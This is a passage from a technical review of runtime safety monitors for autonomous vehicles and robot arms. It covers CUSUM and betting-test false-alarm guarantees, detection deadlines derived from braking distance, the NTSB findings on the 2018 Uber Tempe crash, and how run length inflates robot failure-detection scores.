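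When no hazard is present, each test has an expected value of at most 1, so the expected sum after n frames is at most n. If the alarm requires a sum of T, the mean time to false alarm is therefore at least T frames. This guarantee doesn't require a full model of the score distribution. The review *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes these as, to its authors' knowledge, the first detectors with such a proven bound for many problems of this kind.

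None of these tests requires independent frames, but the factor has to account for what earlier frames predict. For example, if a score has a mean of 0 and a correlation of 0.5 between successive frames, the expected reading after a 2 is 1, even without a hazard. A factor of 1 + 0.2 × score then has an expected value of 1.2, which violates the condition on the expected factor, so the false-alarm bound no longer applies.

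Conformal test martingales, another type of betting test, check whether data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the observations is equally probable. Consecutive video frames are not exchangeable, because frame 2 resembles frame 1 more than it resembles frame 500. A test applied directly to them may raise an alarm merely because the car is driving from one street to another.

### A monitor for barrier certificates

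In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a betting test to check a safety argument while a machine is running. A barrier certificate assigns every state of the machine a nonnegative number B, which is at least 1 outside the safe region. If the expected value of B never rises from one step to the next, the chance that the machine ever leaves the safe region is at most the starting value of B.

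When a neural network learns B from data, the condition may fail in a new environment. The monitor tests it with the factor

1 + λ × (new B − old B),

where the size of the bet, λ, depends only on earlier steps. It grows if B has recently been rising and is zero if B has recently been falling. The evidence therefore does not shrink while B is falling, which reduces the deficit problem. An upper limit of 1 ÷ B on λ keeps the factor from becoming negative.

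Cao and colleagues also vary the alarm threshold over a run of at most K steps. At step t, the threshold is

a^(K − t) ÷ α.

With a = 1, it is constant. With a above 1, it starts high and falls, so early alarms need strong evidence. With a below 1, it starts low and rises, which favours early alarms. The table shows all three for α = 5% and K = 400. The last column gives the highest alarm rate among 1,000 starting states, each run 1,000 times, in a simulated system with a valid certificate.

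| Boundary | Threshold at the start | Threshold at the end | Bound on false alarms per run | Highest measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low at first (a < 1) | 7.4 | 20 | 13.6% | 3.5% |
| Constant (a = 1) | 20 | 20 | 5% | 0.9% |
| High at first (a > 1) | 1,092 | 20 | 5% | 0.1% |

Cao and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable for thresholds fixed in advance. If the threshold is below 1 ÷ α at any step, some evidence process that satisfies the assumptions will exceed the α limit.

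Early alarms prevented many unsafe runs in a test on a simulated robot arm. The arm's controller was a pre-trained network that turns images and instructions into movements, and the researchers added faults such as rotated motion commands or a constant sideways force. A run was unsafe if the arm left a box-shaped workspace. Without a monitor, this happened in 83 of 180 runs. When an alarm stopped the arm, the number fell to 19 with the low early threshold, 40 with the constant one and 65 with the high early one.

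The low threshold has a weaker guarantee. This test used α = 10% and K = 300, which bounds false alarms per run at 27%, though no run without a fault raised an alarm. Some faults were too fast for accumulating evidence to help. In several kinds of run, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before there was enough evidence to raise an alarm.

These alarms mean that the certificate has lost support, but they don't predict that the machine will leave the safe region. The monitor raised an alarm in 137 of the 180 faulty runs, so at least 54 of the alarms came in runs that would have stayed inside the workspace. In another simulated system, 47% of runs had an alarm and none became unsafe. Those alarms count as correct if the hazard is defined as an invalid certificate, but they are all false if it is defined as leaving the safe region.

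The guarantee also applies to each run separately. With a limit of 5%, a fleet that makes 1,000 short runs a day could have up to 50 runs with a false alarm. Cao and colleagues suggest dividing α among the runs if the limit has to cover all of them, but this raises the threshold and makes each test less sensitive.

The method assumes that the monitor can observe the machine's state, and Cao and colleagues leave partly observed systems to future work. This is a serious gap for a perception monitor, because if the car's software calculates B from its own list of objects, a pedestrian missing from the list has no effect on B.

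### A guarantee for a finite window

Das and Ganguly (2026), in *OT-DETECT*, prove a similar limit for CUSUM itself over a fixed number of frames. Their detector looks for cyberattacks on industrial systems, using the differences between sensor readings and a model's predictions. It learns from examples of normal and attacked operation. To allow for errors in those examples, it bases its score on the two distributions, one close to each set of examples, that are hardest to tell apart. CUSUM then accumulates the score.

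For a window of T frames without an attack, they prove that

chance of any false alarm ≤ 2 × exp(−h² ÷ (8V)),

where V is the sum over the T frames of σ², a bound on the random variation of the score in each frame. The proof does not assume independence. It requires that, given the past, the expected score is never positive without an attack, and that large random deviations are about as rare as in a normal distribution. A correlated score can break the first condition just as it breaks a betting test.

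They also limit the delay. If the score rises reliably enough during an attack, there are positive constants θ and c such that

chance that the delay is at least d frames ≤ exp(θh − cd).

A developer can therefore look for a threshold high enough to meet the false-alarm limit and low enough to meet the delay limit. If no such threshold exists, the detector is not guaranteed to meet both.

Assuming so little requires a very high threshold. In the earlier example with normal scores, σ is 1, so V is 600 for one minute at 10 frames per second. To limit the chance of a false alarm in that minute to 1%, the threshold must be about 160, and the accumulated evidence from a hazard would take 320 frames, or 32 seconds, to reach it. With independent frames and known distributions, a threshold of about 9 would be enough, and the delay would be about 19 frames. The guaranteed threshold also grows with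 the square root of the window's length, so it suits short manoeuvres better than whole drives.

Das and Ganguly instead set the threshold for their own tests by simulating a standard model of four connected water tanks, with an attack starting after 250 steps. For one weak attack, a threshold of 10 gave a false alarm in 6% of 150 simulations and an average delay of 46 steps. Raising the threshold to 50 eliminated the false alarms but increased the average delay to 279 steps. Nobody has yet shown how well these guarantees work for camera or lidar monitors.

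### CUSUM on trajectory-prediction errors

In an earlier study, *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo, Banerjee and colleagues (2024) used CUSUM to monitor the errors of neural networks that predict where nearby vehicles will go. They created difficult scenes by slightly altering one frame of a vehicle's recorded path. For one network on ApolloScape, a collection of urban driving recordings, these alterations raised the average prediction error from 1.68 to 4.15 metres.

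They set all detectors to the same mean time to false alarm and measured the delay over 10,000 trials.

| Detector | Delay in samples |
|---|---|
| CUSUM, both error distributions modelled in detail | 3 |
| CUSUM, simplified distribution after the change | 5 |
| CUSUM, both distributions simplified | 8 |
| Z-score against a moving average | 15 |
| Chi-square test | 50 |

The Z-score is a weak baseline for detecting lasting changes because it compares each error with the average of recent errors, which soon includes the change. Comparing the CUSUM versions with each other is more useful. After the change, their scores rose by an average of 1.98, 0.95 and 0.54 per sample, and detection took longer as this information per sample fell, much as the rule predicts.

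The absolute delays are harder to interpret. By the same rule, a delay of 3 samples at 1.98 nats per sample corresponds to a mean time to false alarm of only about 400 samples. In a separate example with a threshold of 7, the alarm came after 14 steps, although at a gain of 1.98 per step it should have come after about four. The paper is also inconsistent about the second network, giving 0.20 nats per sample in one place and 1.01 in another.

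In a car, the delay would be longer than the 3 samples in the table, because the error in a six-frame prediction can be computed only after those six frames have passed.

When the distribution after a change is unknown, Guo and colleagues assume that the change shifts all errors upward by at least some minimum amount, and design CUSUM for that minimum. In their test with a true shift of 2.5, a detector designed for a shift of 1 worked, while detectors designed for 5 and 10 failed. Normal scores with a standard deviation of 1 would behave the same way, since the total then climbs only if the assumed shift is less than twice the true one. Designing for a weak hazard is therefore safer than designing for a strong one.

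### A learned temporal monitor

A neural network can also learn how to combine frames, so nobody has to specify the score distributions. TRIM, a lidar monitor by Yatbaz and colleagues, does this to detect missed objects. For each frame, it summarises the detector's internal activity with five statistics per channel: the mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. A small network then combines the summaries from four frames, covering 1.5 seconds, into one probability that the detector has missed something. Unlike CUSUM, TRIM keeps no running total, so frames older than its window have no effect.

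Yatbaz and colleagues compared it with the same monitor restricted to a single frame.

| Measure | One frame | Four frames |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.686 | 0.704 |
| Per-frame false-alarm rate when catching 80% of error frames | 0.535 | 0.502 |
| Per-frame false-alarm rate when catching 95% of error frames | 0.818 | 0.759 |

The improvement is consistent but small. The best version had a false-alarm rate of 0.239 even when it caught only half of the error frames, and when catching 99% of them, no version was much better than an alarm that is always on. In a larger version of the monitor, a two-frame window gave nearly all of the AUROC gain of an eight-frame window. The reported uncertainty covers only differences between three training runs, so another set of scenes could change the result by more than this uncertainty suggests.

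All of these scores are per frame, so the number of alarms per hour and the detection delay remain unknown. At the 95% setting, the alarm is off in about 1,275 of the 6,019 test frames. The 50 minutes of test frames could contain about 120 separate alarms if the alarm stays on through whole scenes, or about 1,400 if it keeps switching off for one frame at a time. Yatbaz and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure warning time before an error begins, and they plan to study this next.

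The delay rule gives a rough idea of what accumulation could achieve with this monitor. If its scores were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.704 would correspond to a shift of 0.76 standard deviations, which gives 0.29 nats per frame. At two frames per second, CUSUM set to allow one false alarm per hour would take about 31 frames, or 15 seconds, to detect the shift (12 seconds by the closer approximation). This estimate assumes independent frames, but TRIM's overlapping windows make neighbouring scores similar, so the real delay would probably be longer.

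## How much detection delay a vehicle or robot can afford

The acceptable delay depends on how fast the machine moves, how hard it can brake and how far away a hazard first becomes visible. A delay of 12 to 15 seconds, the rough estimate for TRIM, might suit a slow robot in an empty warehouse but would be far too long in city traffic.

### The time budget

A car that travels at speed v and brakes at a constant rate a needs a distance of v² ÷ 2a to stop. At 15 m/s (54 km/h) and 6 m/s², that is 225 ÷ 12, or 18.75 metres. Suppose a stationary object first becomes visible 40 metres ahead. The car can travel for 21.25 metres, or 1.4 seconds, before the brakes must take effect. If the brakes need 0.3 seconds to respond, 1.1 seconds remain, or 11 frames at 10 frames per second. Perception, the monitor and all the filters must together finish within those 11 frames.

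If the object becomes visible at distance D and the brakes take r seconds to respond, then

time for detection = D ÷ v − v ÷ 2a − r.

The table keeps D at 40 metres, a at 6 m/s² and r at 0.3 seconds.

| Speed | Stopping distance | Time until the brakes must act | Frames left for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 2.1 m | 7.6 s | 72 |
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 8.3 m | 3.2 s | 28 |
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 18.75 m | 1.4 s | 11 |
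| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 33.3 m | 0.3 s | 0 |
| 25 m/s (90 km/h) | 52.1 m | none | none |

The allowable delay shrinks quickly with speed because a faster car reaches the object sooner and needs more room to stop. A slippery road also shortens it. If the car can brake at only 3 m/s², stopping from 15 m/s takes 37.5 metres, which leaves 0.17 seconds, less than the brakes need to respond.

The same equation gives the highest safe speed for a given delay. With only the 0.3-second brake delay, the car can travel at 20.2 m/s and still stop within 40 metres. A filter that delays detection by one second lowers this speed to 15.5 m/s, a reduction of about 17 km/h.

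If a car with speed v and braking deceleration a brakes τ seconds too late, it hits the object at a speed of √(2avτ). At 15 m/s, braking one frame too late means hitting the object at 4.2 m/s (15 km/h), and braking half a second too late means hitting it at 9.5 m/s (34 km/h). A late alarm can therefore still make a crash less severe, although it counts as a miss in the episode miss rate.

These figures apply to a stationary object and a full stop. An oncoming car shortens the allowable delay. A crossing pedestrian may lengthen it, because slowing the car a little can give them time to leave its path.

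### Detection before a deadline

A short average delay does not guarantee that alarms meet the deadline. Suppose that a monitor's raw signal is on in 70% of hazard frames, independently of the other frames, and that the alarm requires three such frames in a row. The average wait is 6.4 frames, well within the 11-frame deadline. But in 11% of hazards, the alarm misses the deadline because no run of three occurs in the first 11 frames.

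Transient change detection deals with this problem directly. Egea-Roca, Guépié and colleagues (2022), in *Two Strategies in Transient Change Detection*, define the aim as minimising

the chance that the delay exceeds L frames,

for the least favourable starting time of the hazard, while keeping the chance of a false alarm in any window of m frames at or below α. L is the required time to alert. An alarm at frame 2 is worth no more than one at frame L.

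Minimising the average delay can make sense in other applications. Sokolov, Spivak and Tartakovsky (2022), in *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration*, give air pollution and water contamination as examples, since detecting them is useful even after they end. They contrast these with an attack that reaches its target before the alarm and a radar that must start tracking a target within a short interval, even though the target stays in view much longer. A missed pedestrian resembles the last two cases, because the detector may miss the pedestrian for ten seconds, but the vehicle can brake in time only if the alarm comes within the first second or so.

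The two approaches also limit false alarms differently. CUSUM's usual guarantee concerns the mean time to false alarm, which does not limit the chance of a false alarm in a particular window. A detector that always stays silent for an hour and then almost certainly raises an alarm in the next second has a mean of more than an hour, but it would be a bad choice for a manoeuvre in that second. The guarantee does work in the other direction. Sokolov and colleagues prove that if the chance of a false alarm in the next m frames never exceeds α, given none so far, the mean time to false alarm is at least

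1 + m × (1 − α) ÷ α.

At 10 frames per second, a 1% limit on the chance of a false alarm in any one-minute window gives a mean time to false alarm of 59,401 frames, or about 1.65 hours. For CUSUM with independent frames, the time to a false alarm is roughly exponentially distributed, so the mean nearly determines the chance per window, and vice versa.

A simple detector for this problem is the moving sum, which adds up the log-likelihood ratios of the last L frames at each frame and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. The deadline limits L, whereas CUSUM can sum over as many past frames as the evidence supports. Sokolov and colleagues recommend a window no longer than the shortest change the detector has to catch, because a longer one would include frames from before the change.

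For normally distributed scores that a hazard raises by θ standard deviations, Egea-Roca and colleagues give an upper bound on the chance of missing the deadline:

Φ(z − θ√L).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z depends on the false-alarm limit. If a hazard-free sum exceeds the threshold in one frame out of 36,000, z is about 4.03 and there is at most one false alarm per hour. The table applies the bound to the budgets above, assuming independent frames.

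| Speed | Frames before the deadline | Bound on misses, θ = 1 | Bound on misses, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 72 | 4 in a million | practically 0 |
| 10 m/s | 28 | 10% | practically 0 |
| 15 m/s | 11 | 76% | 0.5% |

The same monitor can be excellent at 18 km/h and nearly useless at 54 km/h. Positive correlation between frames would usually raise the miss rate.

Some systems examine data in separate blocks instead of frame by frame, for example because a network delivers it that way. The block length matters because a hazard can begin just after a block starts. Egea-Roca and colleagues show that when false alarms must be very rare, the best block length is about half the time to alert. A hazard then always fills at least one whole block, or very nearly one, before the deadline.

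One comparison of a moving sum with a block test used a simplified model of satellite navigation, with one measurement per second and 6 seconds to alert. It limited the chance of a false alarm to 2 in 100,000 per 150-second approach and the chance of a miss to 8 in 10,000. The moving sum met both limits for faults of at least 3.4 standard deviations, and the block test met them for faults of at least 4.7.

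In 2022, Egea-Roca and colleagues wrote that the best detector for this criterion was an open question. *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (2026) derives rules that maximise the chance of an alarm within the allowed window. These rules combine the likelihood ratios of only the most recent frames, as the moving sum does.

No detector can avoid the tradeoff between delay and false alarms. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) proves a lower bound on the delay within which a detector can reliably catch a change. For long runs, the bound is approximately

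(ln T + ln(1 ÷ δ)) ÷ c,

where T is the length of the run in frames, δ is the permitted chance of a false alarm during the run, and c depends on how clearly the scores change. Making the run ten times longer adds as many frames to the bound as making false alarms ten times rarer. If the bound exceeds the time budget, the developer has to improve the monitor's score, accept more errors or slow the vehicle down.

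### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, and an operator behind the wheel was there to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

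| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2–2.5 s | The classification changes repeatedly between unknown object, vehicle and bicycle |
| 1.5 s | The software places an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | The software predicts a bicycle fully in the car's path and recognises an emergency |
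| 0.2 s | A one-second suppression of braking ends, and the software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | The operator takes the steering wheel |

For the first 4.4 seconds, the software detected an object but did not recognise the danger. Each time it changed the object's classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not determine that the pedestrian was crossing the road. It also had no provision for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. A record that showed only whether the sensors had detected something would have listed her as detected throughout.

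The next second went to a rule that Uber called "action suppression". NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes its logic:

1. The software declared an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or changing the braking rate faster than 5 m/s³.
2. It then suppressed the planned braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. It did not alert the operator at this stage.
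3. If the hazard was still there after one second and braking within both limits could prevent the collision, it braked up to those limits.
4. If braking within the limits could not prevent the collision, it sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown. It did not brake hard merely to reduce the speed of the impact.

Uber told investigators that it had introduced the rule because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The rule acted as a one-second persistence filter that applied only when there was least time to react. If avoiding a collision already required braking beyond the limits, waiting another second would normally make that harder, so Step 3 could help mainly when the situation had changed, for example because the other road user had moved.

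Even without the suppression, the car would have had little or no room to stop. From the recorded speeds, it was travelling at 43 mph (69 km/h) and was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the software recognised the emergency. Stopping from that speed takes about 27 metres at 7 m/s². Police tests suggested that the car could brake at an average of 9 m/s² on that road, which would have shortened the stop to about 21 metres but left almost no distance for the brakes to respond.

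The limit on how quickly braking could change was even more restrictive. At 5 m/s³, the brakes take 1.4 seconds to build up from zero to 7 m/s², which is longer than the 1.2 seconds available. A rough calculation suggests that immediate braking within both limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph, or to between 20 and 25 mph with the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash. A time budget based on full braking from the first instant would leave out the time the brakes take to build up.

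The car's built-in Volvo safety systems could brake harder, but Uber had disabled them while its own software was driving, partly because the two sets of radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. Automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 variations, because slowing the car gave the pedestrian time to move out of its path. In the other three, it reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph.

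The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It did not name the suppression rule as the probable cause. The operator looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond in time.

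The NTSB found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing safety risks inadequately, overseeing its operators ineffectively and lacking measures against complacency. It attributed all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were that the pedestrian crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that Arizona's transport department did not oversee testing sufficiently. The NTSB also found that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable increased the risk of testing on public roads.

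Uber later removed the suppression in stages and reported no increase in hard braking from false alarms. By then, however, it was testing at up to 25 mph on a one-mile loop, compared with up to 45 mph before, and the car had new prediction software. The result therefore doesn't show how many false alarms the original system would have produced at its original speed without the suppression.

### The last recoverable moment of a robot run

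For a robot arm, no simple braking formula gives the deadline. After an arm grips a block badly, it may still be able to recover, or failure may already be almost certain. *RESCUE* measures this in simulation by saving the state of the robot and its control network at regular intervals, then restarting from each saved state and trying different responses.

The experiments used two control networks that follow written instructions, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on standard tasks of moving objects. There were 1,562 original runs, of which 262 failed, and 128,340 restarts from saved states. After each restart, the robot either continued normally or ran a short scripted recovery, in which it paused, released any object it was holding, pulled back and then resumed the task. Each restart had the time remaining in the original run.

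A saved state counts as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success is at least 50%. The last such state in a run is the recoverability horizon, which is the deadline for an alarm. The estimate initially used four restarts per state and response, and the number of restarts rose to 16 near the boundary.

In the main test of OpenVLA-OFT, 66 runs failed. If the robot simply continued, only 14 of them contained a recoverable state, and the median horizon was step 44 of 220. With the scripted recovery, 33 contained one, and the median was step 64. A better response can therefore make more failures recoverable and allow more time to detect them. But in one test of a deliberately weakened version of the network, the same script reduced the number of recoverable failures from 50 to 43 out of 51.

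The horizon often came before any visible failure. In runs where the robot later dropped an object, the median gap between the horizon and the drop was 34 steps, so even a monitor that recognises dropped objects perfectly would usually be too late to save these attempts.

Assuming the robot simply continued, every real monitor raised its alarm after the horizon in more than half of the failures where the comparison was possible. But the horizon came so early in recoverable OpenVLA-OFT failures that an alarm at a random time was also late in about 73% of them. The fair comparison is therefore with random alarms in the same runs.

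### When false alarms cost more than they save

Even a timely alarm may not be worth acting on. *RESCUE* considers a simple response in which the robot stops, someone resets the task and the robot starts again. It assigns a penalty of 1 to each reset and a time penalty scaled so that a successful run of median length adds 0.1. A false alarm interrupts a run that would have succeeded, so it adds a reset and a new attempt. A correct alarm saves only the time the robot would have spent continuing a failing run, because that run needs a reset anyway.

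The break-even false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs that the monitor can interrupt before its alarms cost more than they save:

break-even rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × d × c × (T − t) ÷ F.

Here p is the share of runs that fail, d is the share of failures with an alarm, c is the cost per step, T is the length of a failing run and t is the average step at which its alarm comes. F, the net cost of a false alarm, is the cost of the reset plus the expected cost of completing the task from a fresh start, minus the cost of the steps the interrupted run had left.

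An ideal detector recognises every failure at the first step, so d is 1 and t is 0. For OpenVLA-OFT, 13.7% of runs failed, so successful runs were 6.3 times as common as failures. Each failed run lasted 220 steps, and a correct alarm at the first step saves 0.23 units. If false alarms come near the end of a run, F is about 1.30, or 5.7 times that saving. The break-even false-alarm rate is then 1 ÷ (5.7 × 6.3), or 2.8%. Across both networks and different timings of false alarms, the limit for an ideal detector was between 2.0% and 3.3%.

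Real monitors have less room for error. One monitor tracked how long the arm had gone without moving more than a centimetre between checks. It caught 88% of OpenVLA-OFT failures, but only at step 133 on average, which lowered the break-even rate to 1.0%. Its threshold was set for a 5% false-alarm rate, but the rate on new runs was 7.25%. Acting on its alarms added 0.08 resets per completed task.

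Another monitor, which uses the control network's internal activity, was much better at ranking failing runs above successful ones. But its threshold, also set for 5%, no longer fit the new data, and it interrupted 26.5% of successful runs in the test, averaged over three training runs. These interruptions added 0.50 resets per completed task, compared with a total of 0.30 without any intervention.

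Choosing thresholds by cost did not solve the problem. In five of eight combinations of monitor and response, the lowest-cost threshold on the tuning data produced no alarms in the test. *RESCUE* also compared several measures of detection and timing with the cost of intervening. The real monitors did better on those measures in 61 of 75 comparisons, but none of the 15 cost comparisons showed them to be better than never intervening.

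### How far these costs apply to driving

The limit of 2.0% to 3.3% is specific to these robots and these prices. All 262 failures were runs that timed out, and the cost model includes no injuries or damage. In driving, a correct alarm can prevent a crash, and that is worth far more than saving the time a robot wastes on a failed attempt. The limit is also a share of runs rather than a rate per hour.

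The underlying comparison does apply if the costs and rates are per hour:

affordable false alarms per hour = hazards per hour × share announced in time × harm avoided per hazard ÷ cost of a false alarm.

For example, suppose that perception errors would cause one crash every 10,000 hours without a monitor, and that the monitor raises an alarm in time to prevent half of these crashes. If the car slows down at each alarm, and a crash is as bad as a million unnecessary slowdowns, the acceptable limit is 50 false alarms per hour. If the car makes an emergency stop instead, and a crash is as bad as 10,000 unnecessary stops, the limit is one false alarm every two hours. These ratios are invented, but they show that the acceptable false-alarm rate depends on how the car responds to an alarm.

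An unnecessary stop can also cause a crash. Uber's records for the 18 months before the Tempe crash list 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test vehicle from behind. The NTSB report does not include how many of these followed unnecessary braking, so they cannot be used to estimate the average harm per false alarm. They do show that developers should consider the traffic behind the car when they assess false alarms.

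The restart method itself would be useful for driving. A developer could save a simulated drive every tenth of a second, brake from each saved state, and find the last one from which the car avoids a collision. Unlike the stopping formula, this would account for crossing pedestrians, slow brakes and following traffic. The simulated road users would have to react to the car.

### Slowing down first and stopping later

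A graded response takes mild action on weak evidence and stronger action if the evidence persists. This can give a filter more time without delaying the first response.

In the example at 15 m/s, suppose the car begins to brake gently at 2 m/s² after the first alarm frame, and brakes fully only if the filter confirms the hazard. Each braking command takes effect after 0.3 seconds. The car now has 18 frames instead of 11 to decide on full braking, and can still stop within 40 metres. If the filter rejects the hazard after 0.3 seconds of gentle braking, the car has slowed by only 0.6 m/s, or about 2 km/h.

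The first stage still needs some protection from flicker. In the one-hour example with independent frames, requiring two "on" frames in a row cuts slowdowns from 356 per hour to about 4 and leaves 17 frames for the decision to brake fully. Three-second false alarms would usually pass both stages.

Some alarms concern general conditions, such as fog or a dirty lens, and give the car time to slow down before any particular object appears. Slowing from 15 to 10 m/s raises the budget from 11 frames to 28 if visibility stays at 40 metres. The same reduction in speed lowers the bound on missed deadlines from 76% to 10% for the moving sum with a shift of one standard deviation.

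*RESCUE* provides some evidence that milder responses help. Replacing the reset with the scripted recovery reduced the extra cost of acting on alarms by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4. Even so, in the two main tests, no monitor had a clearly lower cost than never intervening. The experiment also tested only one milder action, not a sequence that becomes stronger as evidence accumulates.

A mild response is useful only if it begins early enough to leave time for a stronger one. The Tempe software did nothing for a second and then planned a gradual slowdown with 0.2 seconds left before impact.

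## Scoring whole runs: length, stopping rules and error bars

Many tests of robots and simulated vehicles record only whether each run succeeded or failed. Without a list of hazard episodes, nobody can match alarms to hazards, so researchers score the run as a whole. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, count a hit if their monitor raises an alarm at any step of a failed run, and a correct silence if it raises none during a successful run. The usual summary is

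balanced accuracy = (share of failed runs with an alarm + share of successful runs without one) ÷ 2.

A monitor that always raises an alarm scores 0.5, and so does one that never does.

### The highest score in the run

An alarm at any step means the run's highest score exceeded the threshold. *SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detectors for robot arms, makes this explicit and ranks runs by their highest score. A longer run has more steps at which the score could exceed the threshold, so it is more likely to trigger an alarm even if nothing is wrong.

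Suppose a monitor raises alarms at random, 12 times per hour, and that successful runs last one minute while failed runs last three. It flags 45% of the failed runs and 18% of the successful ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.63. At 33 alarms per hour, it would score 0.69. If failed runs are the shorter ones, as when a simulated drive ends at a collision, the bias reverses. With the two lengths swapped, the monitor scores 0.37 at 12 alarms per hour.

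### Calibrating on whole successful runs

A per-frame false-alarm rate does not determine how many runs contain a false alarm, so many robotics papers calibrate on whole runs:

1. Collect M successful runs.
2. Take the highest score in each.
3. Sort these M values and set the threshold at position (M + 1) × (1 − δ), rounded up.

A new successful run then has a false alarm with probability at most δ, because its highest score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With 50 runs and δ = 10%, the threshold is the 46th value. Five of the 51 possible places lie above it, so the probability is 9.8%. With 10 runs and δ = 5%, the threshold would have to be the 11th value, but there are only 10, so no threshold can provide the guarantee.

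The 9.8% is also an average over possible calibration sets. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) gives the distribution of the actual false-alarm rate for a single set. For a set of 50 independent runs, that rate has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points.

*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) explains that with one value per run, only the runs have to be exchangeable, not the frames within them. Changes in the environment, worn hardware or a new task can still break the guarantee, although *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) found that scores on successful runs looked similar for familiar and new tasks. In *RESCUE*, a threshold set for 5% interrupted 26.5% of successful runs.

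Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) calibrated their monitor, FIPER, in this way in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*. FIPER scores how unfamiliar the robot's camera images are and how uncertain its planned movements are, sums each score over a sliding window, and raises an alarm when both sums are unusually high. They averaged their results over false-alarm limits from 1% to 10%.

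| Threshold | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One constant threshold | 59% | 13% |
| A separate threshold for each step | 91% | 35% |

The guarantee covers the constant threshold but not the separate thresholds, which Römer and colleagues chose for their main results. Even the constant threshold exceeded the 10% limit, probably because many test runs used altered objects or starting positions that the calibration runs lacked.

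### A clock in place of the monitor

In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how much of such a score can be explained by run length. They replaced the monitor with a clock, which uses no sensor data and whose score is the number of steps so far. The clock goes through the same calibration and scoring as the monitor.

On PushT, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, the clock reached a balanced accuracy of 0.971 and FIPER reached 0.712. Every failed run lasted the maximum of 38 steps, while 99% of successful runs ended earlier. The clock detected all the failures and raised a false alarm in 6% of successful runs, while FIPER detected 98% of the failures and raised a false alarm in 56% of successful runs.

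Nearly all of the gap therefore comes from false alarms. FIPER does more than flag long runs. In a separate check at one threshold setting, 79% of its alarms in failed PushT runs came before the step by which 95% of the successful calibration runs had ended.

A simple formula limits what length alone can earn. An alarm at step t flags exactly the runs that last longer than t. Write S(t) for the share of successful runs that have ended by step t and F(t) for the share of failed runs that have. The alarm then catches 1 − F(t) of the failures and leaves S(t) of the successes alone, so

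best balanced accuracy from length alone = (1 + D) ÷ 2,

where D is the largest value of S(t) − F(t). A developer can calculate this ceiling from a list of run lengths before testing any monitor. The table gives balanced accuracy on the five tasks that Römer and colleagues used.

| Task | Successful / failed test runs | FIPER | Clock | Length-only ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 255 / 145 | 0.661 | 0.726 | 0.76 |
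| Stacking blocks | 315 / 485 | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.99 |
| PushT | 102 / 198 | 0.712 | 0.971 | 1.00 |
| Folding a rope (real robot) | 10 / 10 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.90 |
| Pushing a chair (real robot) | 10 / 10 | 0.969 | 1.000 | 1.00 |

In the stacking task, the clock's threshold was the length of the longest successful calibration run. No test run lasted longer than that, so the clock never raised an alarm. A better-chosen threshold would have separated successful runs from failed ones almost perfectly.

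Li and colleagues calculated the ceiling for 25 released sets of runs from three research groups. It was at least 0.76 in 21 of them. In the other four, most successful runs continued to the time limit.

The clock also did well against the monitors of Agia and colleagues. On their real chair-pushing robot, it scored 0.90, while versions of their movement monitor, which checks whether successive movement plans agree, scored between 0.75 and 0.85. The highest score, 0.95, came from GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model that judged the robot's video. With only 20 runs, the 95% interval for its lead over the clock is −0.10 to 0.20. The movement monitor adds up its score over the whole run, so the total grows with time. Römer and colleagues had already concluded that such running totals detect failed runs mainly because those runs are longer.

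### Changing only the stopping rule

To isolate the cause, Li and colleagues collected 816 new runs of GR00T N1.7, a pre-trained robot-control network, on four simulated tasks. They first let every run continue to the time limit, even after the robot had succeeded, so all runs of a task had the same length. The clock then scored 0.500. When they cut the same runs at the moment of success, the clock scored 0.965. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.446 to 0.481.

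They acknowledge that the set-up nearly guarantees this result, because every failed run lasts to the limit and the clock's threshold comes from the lengths of successful runs. The experiment mainly shows that this robot usually succeeds well before the limit. Any monitor tested with the second stopping rule could score better because of that difference in run length.

### Comparing runs at the same moment

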